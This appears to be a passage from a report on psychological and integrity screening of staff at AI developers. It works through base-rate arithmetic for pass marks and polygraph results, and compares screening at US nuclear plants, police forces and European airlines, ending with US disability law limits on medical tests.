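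The most reliable way to stop applicants from getting help is to test them in person, under supervision. The US nuclear industry saw the results of neglecting this in the 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice *Improper Administration and Control of Psychological Tests* (1988) describes several failures in the tests plants used to decide who could enter protected areas alone. One plant operator used only 414 of a test's 566 questions. Even after adjusting the scores for the missing questions, it found an error rate of nearly 10 percent.

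Some people took the test unsupervised or even at home. The industry retested 148 contractor employees, 100 of whom already had unescorted access. At least 49 of those 100 needed a follow-up interview with a psychologist, and two lost their jobs. The notice doesn't give the usual rate of follow-up interviews, so some of the 49 may not have been hiding anything. But the plants had let 100 people into protected areas based on results that nobody could trust, however good the test was.

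An AI developer could use an online test for early screening, then retest finalists for critical roles in person, under supervision. It should rely on the supervised score and not treat a lower score in person as proof of cheating. If honest people's scores on the two occasions correlate at .80, about 6 percent of them will drop by a standard deviation or more by chance. Supervision also doesn't stop applicants from exaggerating, so the developer still needs a test that resists faking.

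The person supervising the test should check each applicant's identity, keep phones out of the room and use the complete published version. These rules should also cover staffing agencies and other contractors, since everyone the nuclear plants had to retest worked for a contractor.

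## Setting a pass mark when the feared act is rare

Wherever an employer sets the pass mark, it will reject some people who would have done no harm (false positives) and hire some who go on to do harm (misses). Raising the mark reduces misses but increases false positives. The expected number of each depends on the test's validity, but even more on the base rate, which is the share of applicants who would do harm if hired.

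### Rejecting the lowest tenth

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to an AI developer, that 50 of them (5 percent) would commit serious misconduct if hired, and that the company rejects the 100 with the worst scores on an integrity test. If scores were unrelated to conduct, the company would reject about 5 of the 50. With a validity of .15, it would reject about 8 of them (16 percent), along with about 92 people who would not have committed serious misconduct. With a validity of .30, it would reject about 12 of the 50 (24 percent) and about 88 of the others.

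The calculation assumes that everyone has some tendency towards misconduct, that this tendency and the test scores have a joint normal distribution, and that the 5 percent with the strongest tendency offend. Validity is the correlation between the scores and the tendency. The two validity values used are close to the .15 that the stricter review of integrity tests found for misconduct in employee records and the .32 it found across all its misconduct studies. Real results could be worse if people fake their answers.

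Moving the pass mark changes the numbers but doesn't remove the problem.

| Applicants rejected, out of 1,000 | Future offenders among them (validity .15) | Future offenders among them (validity .30) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 |
| 300 | 21 | 27 |

With a very low pass mark, the company would unfairly reject the fewest applicants, but it would stop almost no offenders. Even with the better test, it would have to turn away 273 harmless applicants to stop just over half of the offenders.

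An employer can choose a pass mark by considering the applicants who score right at it. With a validity of .30, an applicant who only just falls into the lowest tenth has about a 9 percent chance of offending, so there are roughly ten harmless people at that score for every offender. Putting the mark there makes sense if hiring an offender is about ten times as bad as rejecting a harmless applicant. If only 2 percent of applicants would offend, the ratio becomes 24 to 1. Few employers know their base rate well enough to place the mark exactly, but writing the ratio down lets colleagues challenge it.

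### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

When the act is rare, a test wrongly flags many more people for each one it rightly flags. The best-known example involves the polygraph, or lie detector, which records pulse, breathing and similar responses while someone answers questions. The US Energy Department began testing some staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories after an alleged spying case at Los Alamos, and then asked for a scientific review. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), uses a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies.

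In the example, the polygraph has an accuracy index of .90, which means that if one spy and one loyal employee took the test, the spy would look more deceptive nine times in ten. A coin toss would score .50. The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure, and the example includes two possible thresholds for comparison.

| | Strict: set to catch most spies | Lenient: set to limit false alarms |
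|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal staff who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Under the strict setting, 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails. The lenient setting reduces false alarms to about 40 but misses 8 of the 10 spies. It classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but clearing all 10,000 without testing anybody would be right 99.9 percent of the time. A publisher's claim of high overall accuracy is therefore no evidence that a test can identify the few people who commit a rare act.

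A short rule explains these results. The odds that a flagged person is a spy equal the odds before the test multiplied by

(share of spies flagged) / (share of loyal staff flagged)

The strict setting flags 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of loyal staff, so a failed test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five. Those odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 200. Under the lenient setting, a failed test raises the odds about fiftyfold, to roughly 1 to 20. Passing the lenient test barely lowers the risk that someone is a spy, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

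At the same rates, an AI developer with 5,000 staff, 5 of whom would betray it, could expect to flag 4 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 799 others. With the lenient setting, it could expect to flag 1 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 20 others.

Both halves of this example probably overstate the test's accuracy. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of .86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, and thought that laboratory studies overestimate accuracy in practice. If the results for spies and loyal employees follow bell curves of equal spread, a test with an index of .86 that caught 8 of the 10 spies would also flag about 2,500 loyal employees, instead of 1,598.

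Five betrayers in 5,000 may also be far too high an estimate. Taylor and Snow, who studied Americans' motives for treason, estimate that fewer than .001 percent of people with access to classified information ever commit it, or fewer than 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would have at most about one chance in twenty of employing a traitor, but the strict setting would still flag about 800 people. The estimate can't include spies who were never caught, and trade secrets may tempt more people than treason does. The right figure for an AI developer is therefore unknown, but it would have to be far higher for the test to be useful.

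Questionnaires do worse than the polygraph in the example. Suppose an integrity test correlated at .30 with the tendency to betray an employer, which is a generous assumption. If a company screened 5,000 applicants, 5 of whom would betray it if hired, and rejected the lowest-scoring tenth, it would stop about 2 of the 5 and turn away 498 harmless people. To stop 4 of the 5, it would have to reject about 2,100 applicants.

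Two-person approval reduces the danger from all 5 betrayers, including those who would pass the test, without denying any applicant a job. If the only alternative to testing were doing nothing, the damage that stolen model weights could do would be a serious argument for accepting hundreds of wrongful rejections.

### Screening after the anthrax attacks

After the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax attacks on the laboratory scientist Bruce Ivins, officials and scientists debated whether laboratories should use psychological tests to identify potential attackers before they acted. A National Research Council committee convened on the question in 2009 concluded that no single test could screen out every potential terrorist. It knew of no study linking integrity test scores to security betrayals, but accepted that laboratories might reasonably use integrity tests and clinical inventories for other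 purposes. It expected both to have the same difficulty as the polygraph in identifying someone who would commit a rare act.

The government already checked everyone who wanted to work with the most dangerous pathogens by searching databases for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction. The check did not include a psychological test. It had led the government to reject 192 of 31,349 applications, or about 0.6 percent.

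That number might mean that the check was too lax, or it might equally mean that laboratories had already weeded out unsuitable people before applying on their behalf. The committee pointed out that nobody knew how many dangerous applicants there had been, so the rejection rate couldn't show whether the process was flawed. A company that rejects 1 percent of its applicants after a personality test likewise can't tell from the rate whether it has excluded the right people, or whether any of them needed to be excluded.

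Of the 192 people rejected, 58 appealed and 22 won. Appeals could correct only factual errors, so at least one rejection in nine was based on such an error. An applicant can prove that a criminal record belongs to someone else, but people rejected because of a psychological test have no comparable remedy, since they can't prove that they would never have stolen anything.

Footnote 10 in the committee's chapter on personnel wrongly defines a false positive as a deceptive person whom the test identifies as truthful, which is a false negative. The sentence that the footnote explains comes from the 2003 polygraph study, which uses the term in the ordinary sense of a loyal employee who fails the test. That sentence warns that limiting false positives means catching fewer serious offenders, which would make no sense under the footnote's definition.

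The committee also raised a possible harm that the arithmetic leaves out. Applicants who find screening intrusive or unfair may resent it even if they pass, and resentment is one reason insiders act. However, the committee found no clear evidence that screening changes how people behave once hired.

### What moved American spies

If most betrayers shared a motive they already had when they applied, a test aimed at that motive might do better than the general figures suggest. The fullest evidence comes from *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study by the Pentagon's personnel security research centre of 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. The table shows the sole or main motive of each.

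| Motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

In the newer data, money played some part for 37 of the 67 most recent offenders, or more than half. It was the only motive for 7 of them and the main one for another 18. The earlier count of about 170 spies had made greed look very rare as a motive, because it included only one person since 1990 who had spied solely for money. The 28 percent in Herbig's summary is money's share of all recorded motives, and most of these offenders had more than one.

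Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, have grown to rival money as a motive for spying. Part of the increase comes from a wider definition of espionage. Classic spying for a foreign government accounted for 94 percent of the first group but 78 percent of the last, which also includes leakers and people who broke export laws. The coding of motives is also uncertain because it relied on published accounts, and many spies explained themselves only after they were caught.

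A test of attitudes to theft might therefore have helped identify some recent offenders, but probably not the 24 who put another country or cause first. Disgruntlement is even harder to predict, because the grievance is usually about how the employer has treated someone, and applicants have not yet worked there.

The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, shows how several motives can develop together mid-career. Herbig reports that Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who was secretly supplying information to China, befriended Bergersen when Bergersen was thinking of retiring into consulting. Kuo took him to restaurants and Las Vegas, paid for his gambling and promised him a partnership in a new firm. Kuo asked first for public reports, then restricted ones and finally secrets, which Bergersen believed were going to Taiwan.

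Shortly before they began spying, a third of the 209 also reportedly had trouble with debt, and a tenth had marital problems. But millions of loyal employees have debts too. If one employee in ten had debt trouble, and the figure of one in three for spies were accurate, debt would raise a person's risk of becoming a spy from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 30,000. That evidence could justify offering help to staff with money problems, but not rejecting them.

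### Studies that start from known insiders

Research on insiders' personalities often makes prediction look easier than it is. *Malicious Insiders* (2016) compared 30 malicious insiders with 30 harmless ones and found that antisocial personality, avoidant personality and disruptive mood distinguished the groups. Half the people in this sample were malicious. If a profile flagged 80 percent of the malicious insiders and 16 percent of the others, as the polygraph does in the strict example, 83 percent of the people it flagged in the study would be malicious. In a workforce with one malicious insider per 1,000 people, about 0.5 percent of those flagged would be malicious.

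Comparisons like this one are also made after the crime. A researcher who knows that someone sold secrets may read arrogance into old anecdotes, and years of deceit or an arrest may have changed the person's personality.

Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, considered whether the US Defense Department should test most or all of its applicants. They reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine experts on psychological assessment. They started from the critical pathway model, which describes how some people with particular traits or disorders become attackers after personal stress, worrying behaviour and failures by the organisation. The model describes past cases and doesn't predict new ones, and its originators accept that only a small minority of people with the traits ever act.

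The traits that came up most often were narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), which psychologists call the dark triad. Baweja and colleagues considered the link between personal traits and insider attacks well supported, but expected it to be small on average. They found few studies with any psychological data on insiders, and most of those relied on assessments after the event. They concluded that large-scale screening was premature. All nine experts favoured testing more applicants than the department then did, but not every applicant.

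Research since then has done more to explain how insiders think than to identify them in advance. *Malicious insider threats in cybersecurity* (2025) found that Machiavellianism shapes how people see a situation and how they justify malicious intentions. This may help explain why one employee regards copying a file as theft and another as fair compensation. But many people who can imagine a justification never act on it, so a test that predicts justifications may not predict thefts. Saddiqa et al. (2025) systematically reviewed research on insider threats, including work on dark traits, and still found gaps in the evidence and called for stronger theory.

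Baweja and colleagues recommend studying how test scores relate to the more common misconduct that sometimes precedes an attack. An AI developer could study how scores relate to unapproved copying of model weights. It would learn whether the test predicts shortcuts, but would still have to guess whether it predicts betrayal.

### Deterrence without accuracy

Supporters of testing can accept all this arithmetic and still argue that a test deters bad applicants or prompts people to confess. The National Research Council's polygraph committee thought both effects plausible, but pointed out that they depend on what people believe about the test, not on its accuracy. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a fake one they believe works.

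This deterrent benefit is fragile, because people have less reason to fear a test once they learn that it has little validity, and an AI developer's applicants could find the research in minutes. A questionnaire is also a weaker threat than a polygraph, because people know it doesn't measure their pulse. Screening can also deter innocent people. The committee warned that polygraph screening could discourage people with scarce and valuable skills from joining an organisation, or persuade them to leave.

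Confessions can make a programme look more successful than it is. The committee found that federal agencies had no consistent view of whether the polygraph was meant to catch major security violations or to produce any admissions, however minor. An agency that counts admissions could report hundreds of successes without finding a spy. An employer that wants to claim deterrence as a benefit should decide beforehand what would count as evidence of it, such as fewer unapproved transfers after testing begins than in a comparable untested team.

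The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the department's programme shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006 and 2007. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but it doesn't make each alarm more likely to be correct. If an AI developer gave the strict test only to 50 engineers with access to model weights, about 8 would fail. Unless these engineers were more likely than other staff to be betrayers, each of the 8 would still have only about a 1 in 200 chance of being one. That chance would be higher if foreign agencies or competitors targeted the group. If 1 in 100 of the engineers were betrayers, about 1 failure in 21 would be genuine.

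### A low score as a reason to look further

A more promising defence is that employers could use low scores to decide whom to investigate more closely, rather than whom to reject. The National Research Council recommended that if agencies used the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a trigger for a detailed investigation. Doctors often work this way, giving many people a cheap test and then giving a more accurate one to those who test positive.

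In theory, repeated testing works quite well. In the company with 5 betrayers among 5,000 staff, the first strict test flags 4 betrayers and 799 loyal employees. If those flagged took a second test with the same accuracy, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 3 betrayers and 128 loyal employees would still be flagged. A third such test would reduce this to between 2 and 3 betrayers and about 20 loyal employees.

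The assumption about errors is weak, because someone who fails one questionnaire by describing their faults frankly will probably fail the next one for the same reason. A second questionnaire would therefore clear far fewer innocent people than the calculation suggests. The second stage needs a different kind of evidence. Baweja and colleagues describe one possible procedure, in which a clinician interviews the person and then scores them on a scale designed for security work. It takes at least three hours per person, so assessing 803 people would take more than 2,400 hours. Clinicians who tried it at the Energy Department thought it added something, but their opinion doesn't show that it predicts betrayal.

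Medicine also has an accurate second test, which employers lack. The National Research Council knew of no such test to follow the polygraph, and found no serious research on combining several methods of security screening. Investigators looking into a current spy can search for payments, contacts and copied files. But a job applicant who will betray the company in three years, after a quarrel or an approach from a stranger, may have done nothing yet and may not even have considered it, so a thorough inquiry would rightly clear them.

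Staged screening suits ordinary misconduct much better, because it is more common and often leaves a record with previous employers. Among the same 1,000 applicants, the 100 who score lowest on the test with a validity of .30 include 12 future offenders. Suppose careful reference checks would expose half of the offenders and wrongly implicate 5 percent of the harmless applicants, whatever their test scores. If the company checked only the 100 low scorers, it would reject about 6 offenders and 4 harmless people, instead of the 12 and 88 it would reject by turning away every low scorer. If it checked all 1,000, it would stop 25 offenders but wrongly reject about 48 people, and do ten times as much work. A company that can thoroughly check everyone it is about to hire for a critical role doesn't need a questionnaire to decide whom to check.

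## How nuclear plants, police forces and airlines screen staff, and with what results

US nuclear plants use a poor test score mainly as a reason to look further, under the federal rule 10 CFR 73.56, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. Police forces and European airlines also test people before trusting them with the work, but they leave more to the judgement of a psychologist or the employer.

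### How a nuclear plant decides whom to trust

The rule covers everyone who may enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort. It also covers people who could affect safety or security by computer, even from off site, and the officials who decide who gets access. An AI developer that used this definition would screen remote administrators and the people who approve requests for access to model weights.

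The plant starts with a background check, which requires the applicant's written consent. The plant confirms the applicant's identity, reviews their credit and criminal history, and asks people outside the family about the applicant's reputation. For a first application, it examines the past three years of work and tries to contact every employer from the most recent year. The applicant can see what the plant has collected and correct mistakes.

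First-time applicants also take a standardised test that looks for signs of mental disorder or disturbed personality. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist must set a threshold for each scale in advance, which makes it harder to be lenient with someone the plant urgently needs. Anyone whose scores suggest a problem then has a clinical interview. The interview matters because a test with many scales flags many healthy people. If each of ten unrelated scales flagged 2 percent of them, together they would flag about 18 percent. After the interview, a reviewing official at the plant weighs the psychologist's findings with the other evidence about the applicant.

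A clinician interviews people in the most critical jobs whatever they score on the questionnaire, so applicants can't avoid the interview by giving flattering answers. This group includes reactor operators, armed guards, staff who know the plant's defence plans, people who grant access to others, and administrators who run or secure the plant's computer networks. The plant must reassess them at least every five years. Other workers need a new assessment only if they have gone without access for more than a year.

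Everyone with access must watch for worrying behaviour in colleagues and report it. They learn what to look for and pass an examination before they start, then take refresher training about once a year. They must also report their own arrests, and a supervisor reviews each of them annually. If a report gives the reviewing official reason to doubt someone, the official must withdraw that person's access during the investigation. A malicious or mistaken report can therefore take an innocent worker off the job, at least temporarily.

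A worker who loses access can learn the grounds, supply more information and ask for an independent internal review, but must stay out in the meantime. No other plant may let the worker in, even under escort, until it has completed the full process for a new applicant, so someone wrongly screened out can lose much more than one job.

### The stricter programme for nuclear weapons work

The US Energy Department runs a more intensive scheme for people whose jobs give them access to nuclear weapons or the material for them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, which the department amended in the summer of 2026, requires an interview even when someone's test result is clean. According to the department's *What Is the HRP?*, each candidate takes a test and has a semi-structured interview before certification. Recertification requires another interview, with a new test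 every third year or whenever there is a reason for one.

The programme monitors people much more closely after certification than power plants do. The version of the rule published by FindLaw requires annual reviews by a supervisor, a doctor, a manager and the department's security staff, along with at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test. Some positions may also require a polygraph. A power plant can go five years without reassessing a reactor operator psychologically, and relies on colleagues to notice a change before then.

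An AI developer could easily copy two features of the weapons programme. First, the employer must give the psychologist an analysis of the person's tasks before the assessment begins, a requirement also reproduced on FindLaw. The psychologist would then know, for example, that an incident responder's job involves long nights on call or that an evaluator's involves unwelcome news. Second, under the text in force at the start of 2025, also on FindLaw, the psychologist could give the results only to the programme's doctors. This confidentiality protects staff and keeps the scores from influencing managers' later ratings.

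### Evidence on the nuclear test requirement

Nuclear plants must audit their access programmes about every two years. Auditors can confirm that the right person gave the right test and held the follow-up interviews. But a plant could pass every audit even if its test results were unrelated to how people later behaved.

The industry has tested its guards more directly, through "force-on-force" exercises in which a mock attacking team tries to reach the equipment that keeps a reactor cool. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the regulator had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them, or 47 percent, the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Personality tests can't be tested as directly, because nobody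 can give an employee a real wish to sabotage a reactor and then check whether the test detects it.

The industry's own evidence can also look stronger than it is. For example, two contractor employees lost their jobs after plants retested staff in the 1980s, but nobody knows whether either would have done any harm.

Researchers could study problems more ordinary than sabotage, because the rule lets some people who exceed a threshold on the test start work after a psychologist interviews and clears them. Researchers could compare how often these workers and their unflagged colleagues later lose access for cause. Suppose that the industry pooled records on 50,000 workers, that 2,500 of them had been flagged and then cleared, and that 1 percent of the unflagged workers lost access within five years. About 25 of the flagged workers would lose access if their risk were the same as their colleagues',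 and about 50 if it were double, a difference far too large to be due to chance. At a single plant with 1,000 workers, the expected numbers would be half a case and one case, which are too small to tell apart.

Supervisors and reviewing officials would have to be unaware of who had been flagged. Even then, the study would measure only what the score adds after an interview. If flagged workers were no riskier than others, the test might be useless, or the interviews might have removed the people the test had rightly flagged. To tell which explanation was right, the researchers would need to know how many people failed the interview and why, and ideally how they fared in other jobs.

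### The 2026 proposal to drop the assessment at some plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) has proposed to exempt some plants from having to assess staff psychologically. The proposal, published in June, is part of a large revision of security rules that President Trump ordered in May 2025.

To qualify for the exemption, a plant would have to show that it has no "achievable target set". A target set is, roughly, a group of equipment and safety measures whose loss would lead to a release of radiation above a fixed dose limit. It is achievable if attackers of the strength that plants must plan for could defeat it and nobody could then prevent the release. The plant would have to show that its design alone would keep any release below the limit, without relying on operators, alarms, guards or anything else that has to act at the time.

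Such a plant would no longer have to give initial or later psychological tests and interviews. It could also replace the training and examination on behavioural observation with brief guidance along the lines of "If you see something, say something". Background checks and the duty to report worrying behaviour would remain. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* already allows this lighter programme at qualifying plants licensed under a newer framework, which the commission adopted in March 2026. The proposal would extend it to plants licensed under the older rules. Most of the plants that benefit would probably be new designs, because today's large reactors depend heavily on operators and guards.

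The commission says the lighter programme would suit these plants because people there could do less damage. It does not argue that the test fails to predict misconduct. In the same proposal, it would drop repeated checks of workers' credit histories at all plants, citing experience that they have added little and that criminal record updates and observation by colleagues identify problems better.

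The argument for relaxing screening where staff could not cause a disaster is good if the analysis of what people could do is right. That analysis is harder to confirm for an employee than for an outside attacker. An employee may have months to learn how the plant works, can make small changes one at a time, and may know which assumptions in the safety analysis are weak. The exemption would also relax screening for the people best placed to find a flaw in the analysis. If the analysis is right, though, keeping full screening would subject workers to intrusive tests, and wrongly exclude a few of them, to prevent a disaster that none of them could cause.

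An AI developer could apply the same reasoning to its own roles, especially the ban on counting active measures. If an engineer needs a second person's approval to copy a model's weights, that safeguard depends on a colleague paying attention, so it would not justify an exemption under the nuclear rule. Hardware that physically cannot send out more than a tiny fraction of the weights might justify one. Few developers could claim this for every route out of their systems, but those that could would have a much better reason to skip testing than its cost.

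Public criticism has been about other parts of the plan. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that owners could rely on local police instead of their own armed force. It does not mention psychological assessment. Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, thinks the changes would undo nearly all the improvements made after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also recalls that two campaigners asked the commission to improve the vetting of nuclear workers soon after those attacks. The objection about radiation releases is indirectly relevant to the exemption, because a plant's claim that nobody could cause a serious release depends on which releases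 count as serious.

Supporters of the framework include the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors. In a summary of the group's public comment, McGuire calls the framework a responsible approach that avoids unnecessary limits on civilian nuclear technology. The commission estimates that the whole package would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. That total includes changes to drug testing, guards and audits, so it is a poor guide to the cost of psychological assessment.

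The public comment period closed on 27 July. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, gives 12 January 2027 as the planned date of the final rule. Until a final rule takes effect, plants under the older framework must keep testing.

### Police forces

Police psychologists usually see each candidate after the agency has made a conditional job offer. The candidate takes at least one written test, and in California at least two, one for mental disorder and one for normal personality. The psychologist also reads the background investigation and interviews every candidate, even those with unremarkable scores, then gives an opinion on whether the candidate is suitable. The agency makes the decision, but it rarely hires someone its psychologist has found unsuitable, and some states forbid it.

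Police screening has been studied much more than nuclear plant screening, because agencies hire thousands of officers and record complaints against them. Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2004), in *Personality Testing in Law Enforcement Employment Settings*, combined 78 studies and found a modest relation between personality test scores and officers' performance. The relation was strongest for the California Psychological Inventory, which measures normal personality, and weaker for the MMPI and for an inventory designed for police screening. Scores were also more closely related to officers' current performance than to their future performance, which is what an employer choosing between applicants needs to predict.

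A test of normal personality probably did better because most police applicants have no mental disorder. Their scores on a clinical inventory therefore cluster at the healthy end and do little to predict which of them will be good officers. The MMPI could still serve its own purpose well, which is to identify the few applicants with a serious problem, even if its scores have a low correlation with performance across a whole department.

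Newer studies look at problem behaviour instead of overall performance. The best known is *MMPI-2-RF Predictors of Police Officer Problem Behavior* (Tarescavage, Corey and Ben-Porath, 2015), which used the MMPI-2-RF, a 2008 version of the inventory shortened to 338 questions. It followed 712 candidates at two police departments in the American Midwest, which hired 426 of them. For most of those hired, the researchers had supervisors' ratings of problem behaviour and records of complaints from the public. They analysed later conduct for men only, because the departments had hired too few women.

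Several scales correlated with later problems, particularly the scales for impulsive or rule-breaking behaviour and for unusual or suspicious thinking. The correlations were generally moderate to large after correction for range restriction. Men who scored above certain cut-offs were up to ten times as likely as others to show a particular problem. These cut-offs were lower than the one clinicians normally use, which suggests that a police force that acted only on scores in the clinical range would miss most of the useful warnings.

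These results are more relevant than most because the candidates took the test while applying and the outcomes came later. The size of the effects is less certain. If a scale correlates with later problems at .15 among the men a department hired, and scores varied twice as widely among its applicants, correcting for that difference nearly doubles the correlation, to .29. Some correction is justified because the departments had screened candidates psychologically.

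The tenfold risk also calls for caution, because it is the largest of many comparisons. The researchers tested the inventory's 42 scales of personality and disorder against more than one outcome and at more than one cut-off. Even if the figure were exact, most officers above the cut-off might cause no problem. Suppose that 40 of 400 officers score above it, and that 20 percent of them cause a certain problem, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The cut-off would identify 8 of about 15 problem officers, but 32 of the 40 flagged officers would not have caused the problem. Ben-Porath helped to develop the inventory, so a replication by researchers with no stake in it would be valuable.

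A smaller companion study by the same group and Brewster, *Use of Prehire MMPI-2-RF Scores to Predict Supervisor Ratings of Police Officer Performance* (2015), compared 131 officers' scores before hiring with their supervisors' later ratings. A sample of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an uncorrected correlation of about .24, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. The study is therefore likely to miss many of the weak correlations typical of personality tests, and to exaggerate those it finds.

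The MMPI-3 replaced the MMPI-2-RF in 2020. It keeps most of the same scales, so the earlier results probably carry over to some extent. But the publisher changed some items and used a new reference group, so a department's old cut-offs may not flag the same people on the new version.

Sellers of the newer test may cite three kinds of study, but only one shows prediction. In the first, high scorers had been dismissed from more jobs before they applied, so the test reflects their history, which a background check could establish more directly. In the second, high scorers receive worse ratings from the psychologist who assesses them, but this may be partly circular because the psychologist has usually seen the scores. Employers should look for the third kind, in which officers took the test before they were hired and someone who had not seen their scores recorded what they did afterwards.

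Dilchert and colleagues' recent study of officers' past conduct meets part of this standard without a questionnaire. It found a sixfold risk among officers disciplined by earlier employers, but this can't be compared with the tenfold risk because the two figures are for different outcomes.

### Airlines after the Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, found in its final report a year later that Lubitz had interrupted his pilot training in 2008 because of depression and returned the next year after doctors judged him recovered. His symptoms began again in December 2014. He saw several doctors, one of whom, two weeks before the crash, recommended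 treatment in a psychiatric hospital. He hid this from his employer, and other pilots have also hidden illnesses.

The European Union responded with a 2018 regulation, which has applied since February 2021. Airlines must make sure that pilots have had a psychological assessment before they start flying passengers or cargo on normal services. The assessment should identify the pilot's psychological attributes and suitability for the work, and reduce the chance that those attributes will interfere with safe flying. Under official guidance, it should cover mental abilities, personality, social skills and professional competence, and a psychologist with knowledge of aviation should carry it out or oversee it. Small operators may use a simpler internal assessment. The regulation also requires airlines to give pilots access to a support programme, where they can discuss problems with trained colleagues.

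This assessment is more like personnel selection than screening for mental illness, which remains the job of the doctors who issue pilots' medical certificates. Many large airlines already selected pilots this way, so the regulation mostly made their existing practice compulsory. Any benefit would have to come mainly from airlines that had done less.

The regulation would probably not have stopped Lubitz. He had passed the selection for his airline group's flight school before the depression that interrupted his training, and instructors later rated his flying above standard. He became a Germanwings co-pilot in mid-2014, about six months before his symptoms returned, so even a perfect assessment of his mental state on his first day of line flying would have been out of date by the following March. The assessor might have identified his history as a risk, but the doctors who certified him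 already knew about it.

Deliberate crashes are too rare for crash records to show whether the requirement works. Suppose that without it a pilot would deliberately crash a European airliner once every 20 years on average. Even if the assessment did nothing, there would be about a 75 percent chance of no such crash between February 2021 and December 2026. Airlines could learn more from common outcomes, such as failed training, poor results in simulator checks or dismissals for misconduct. These would show whether the assessment helps airlines choose good pilots, which is part of its stated purpose, but would reveal very little about whether it prevents deliberate crashes.

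American regulators responded differently to the same crash. An expert committee advising the Federal Aviation Administration did not recommend routine psychological testing of pilots, because it found no convincing evidence that testing would improve safety. It favoured better support for pilots and more training for the doctors who examine them. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the American experts were mainly considering tests for mental illness, while the European requirement is largely about suitability for the job.

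Within days of the crash, the European regulator also recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times, a measure that did not depend on predicting anyone's behaviour. A member of the cabin crew would step in when one pilot left. In 2016 the regulator let airlines decide after assessing the risks themselves, and the Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. Critics had pointed out that it would keep the cockpit door open longer and give more people access to the controls.

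### Comparing the three sectors

| | Who takes the test | What a score can decide alone | What researchers or regulators have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Everyone with unescorted access, and people who could affect safety or security by computer | Whether someone outside the critical jobs needs an interview | Whether plants follow the procedure |
| US police | Nearly all applicants at larger agencies | Usually nothing, since a psychologist interviews every candidate | Supervisors' ratings, complaints and discipline after hiring |
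| European airlines | Pilots before they start line flying | Depends on how the airline designs its selection | Mainly training and flying results |

The amount of evidence in each sector depends heavily on how often things go wrong. Police forces can study complaints because they receive many of them. Reactor sabotage and deliberate plane crashes are too rare to study in the same way, so nuclear and aviation regulators have had to justify screening by how terrible the outcome would be. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it doesn't show whether a particular test works.

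Nuclear plants and police forces often use similar clinical inventories, but applying the police results to plant workers is risky because misconduct takes different forms in the two jobs. Many complaints against officers arise from confrontations with strangers, where a quick temper or suspicion can do immediate harm. A control room operator has few such encounters and might show the same traits by hiding a mistake from a colleague. An engineer at an AI developer is in much the same position, so the scales that predict complaints against police officers may not predict careless handling of model weights.

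## Legal limits, unfair exclusion and concealed illness

A federal rule requires US nuclear plants to test their staff. No such rule covers AI developers, so a developer that wants to test its engineers has to justify each test under ordinary employment law.

### Medical tests and the job offer

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers from giving any medical examination before a job offer. Between the offer and the first day of work, an employer may examine people if it examines everyone entering the same category of job. Examinations of current employees must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. Guidance from the EEOC, the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law, defines a medical examination as one that seeks information about physical or mental impairments or health. A test designed and used only to measure things such as honesty, tastes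 and habits is not medical.

The leading case on clinical inventories is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Three brothers sued a chain of rental stores that required staff to answer 502 MMPI questions to be considered for promotion. The company said it used the test only to measure personality, and that someone might score high on depression after losing his keys that morning. The judges asked why an employer would want to reject someone for promotion because of that. The court thought it didn't matter that no psychologist had interpreted the answers. It ruled that the MMPI was a medical examination because someone with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale and lose the promotion however the company scored the test.

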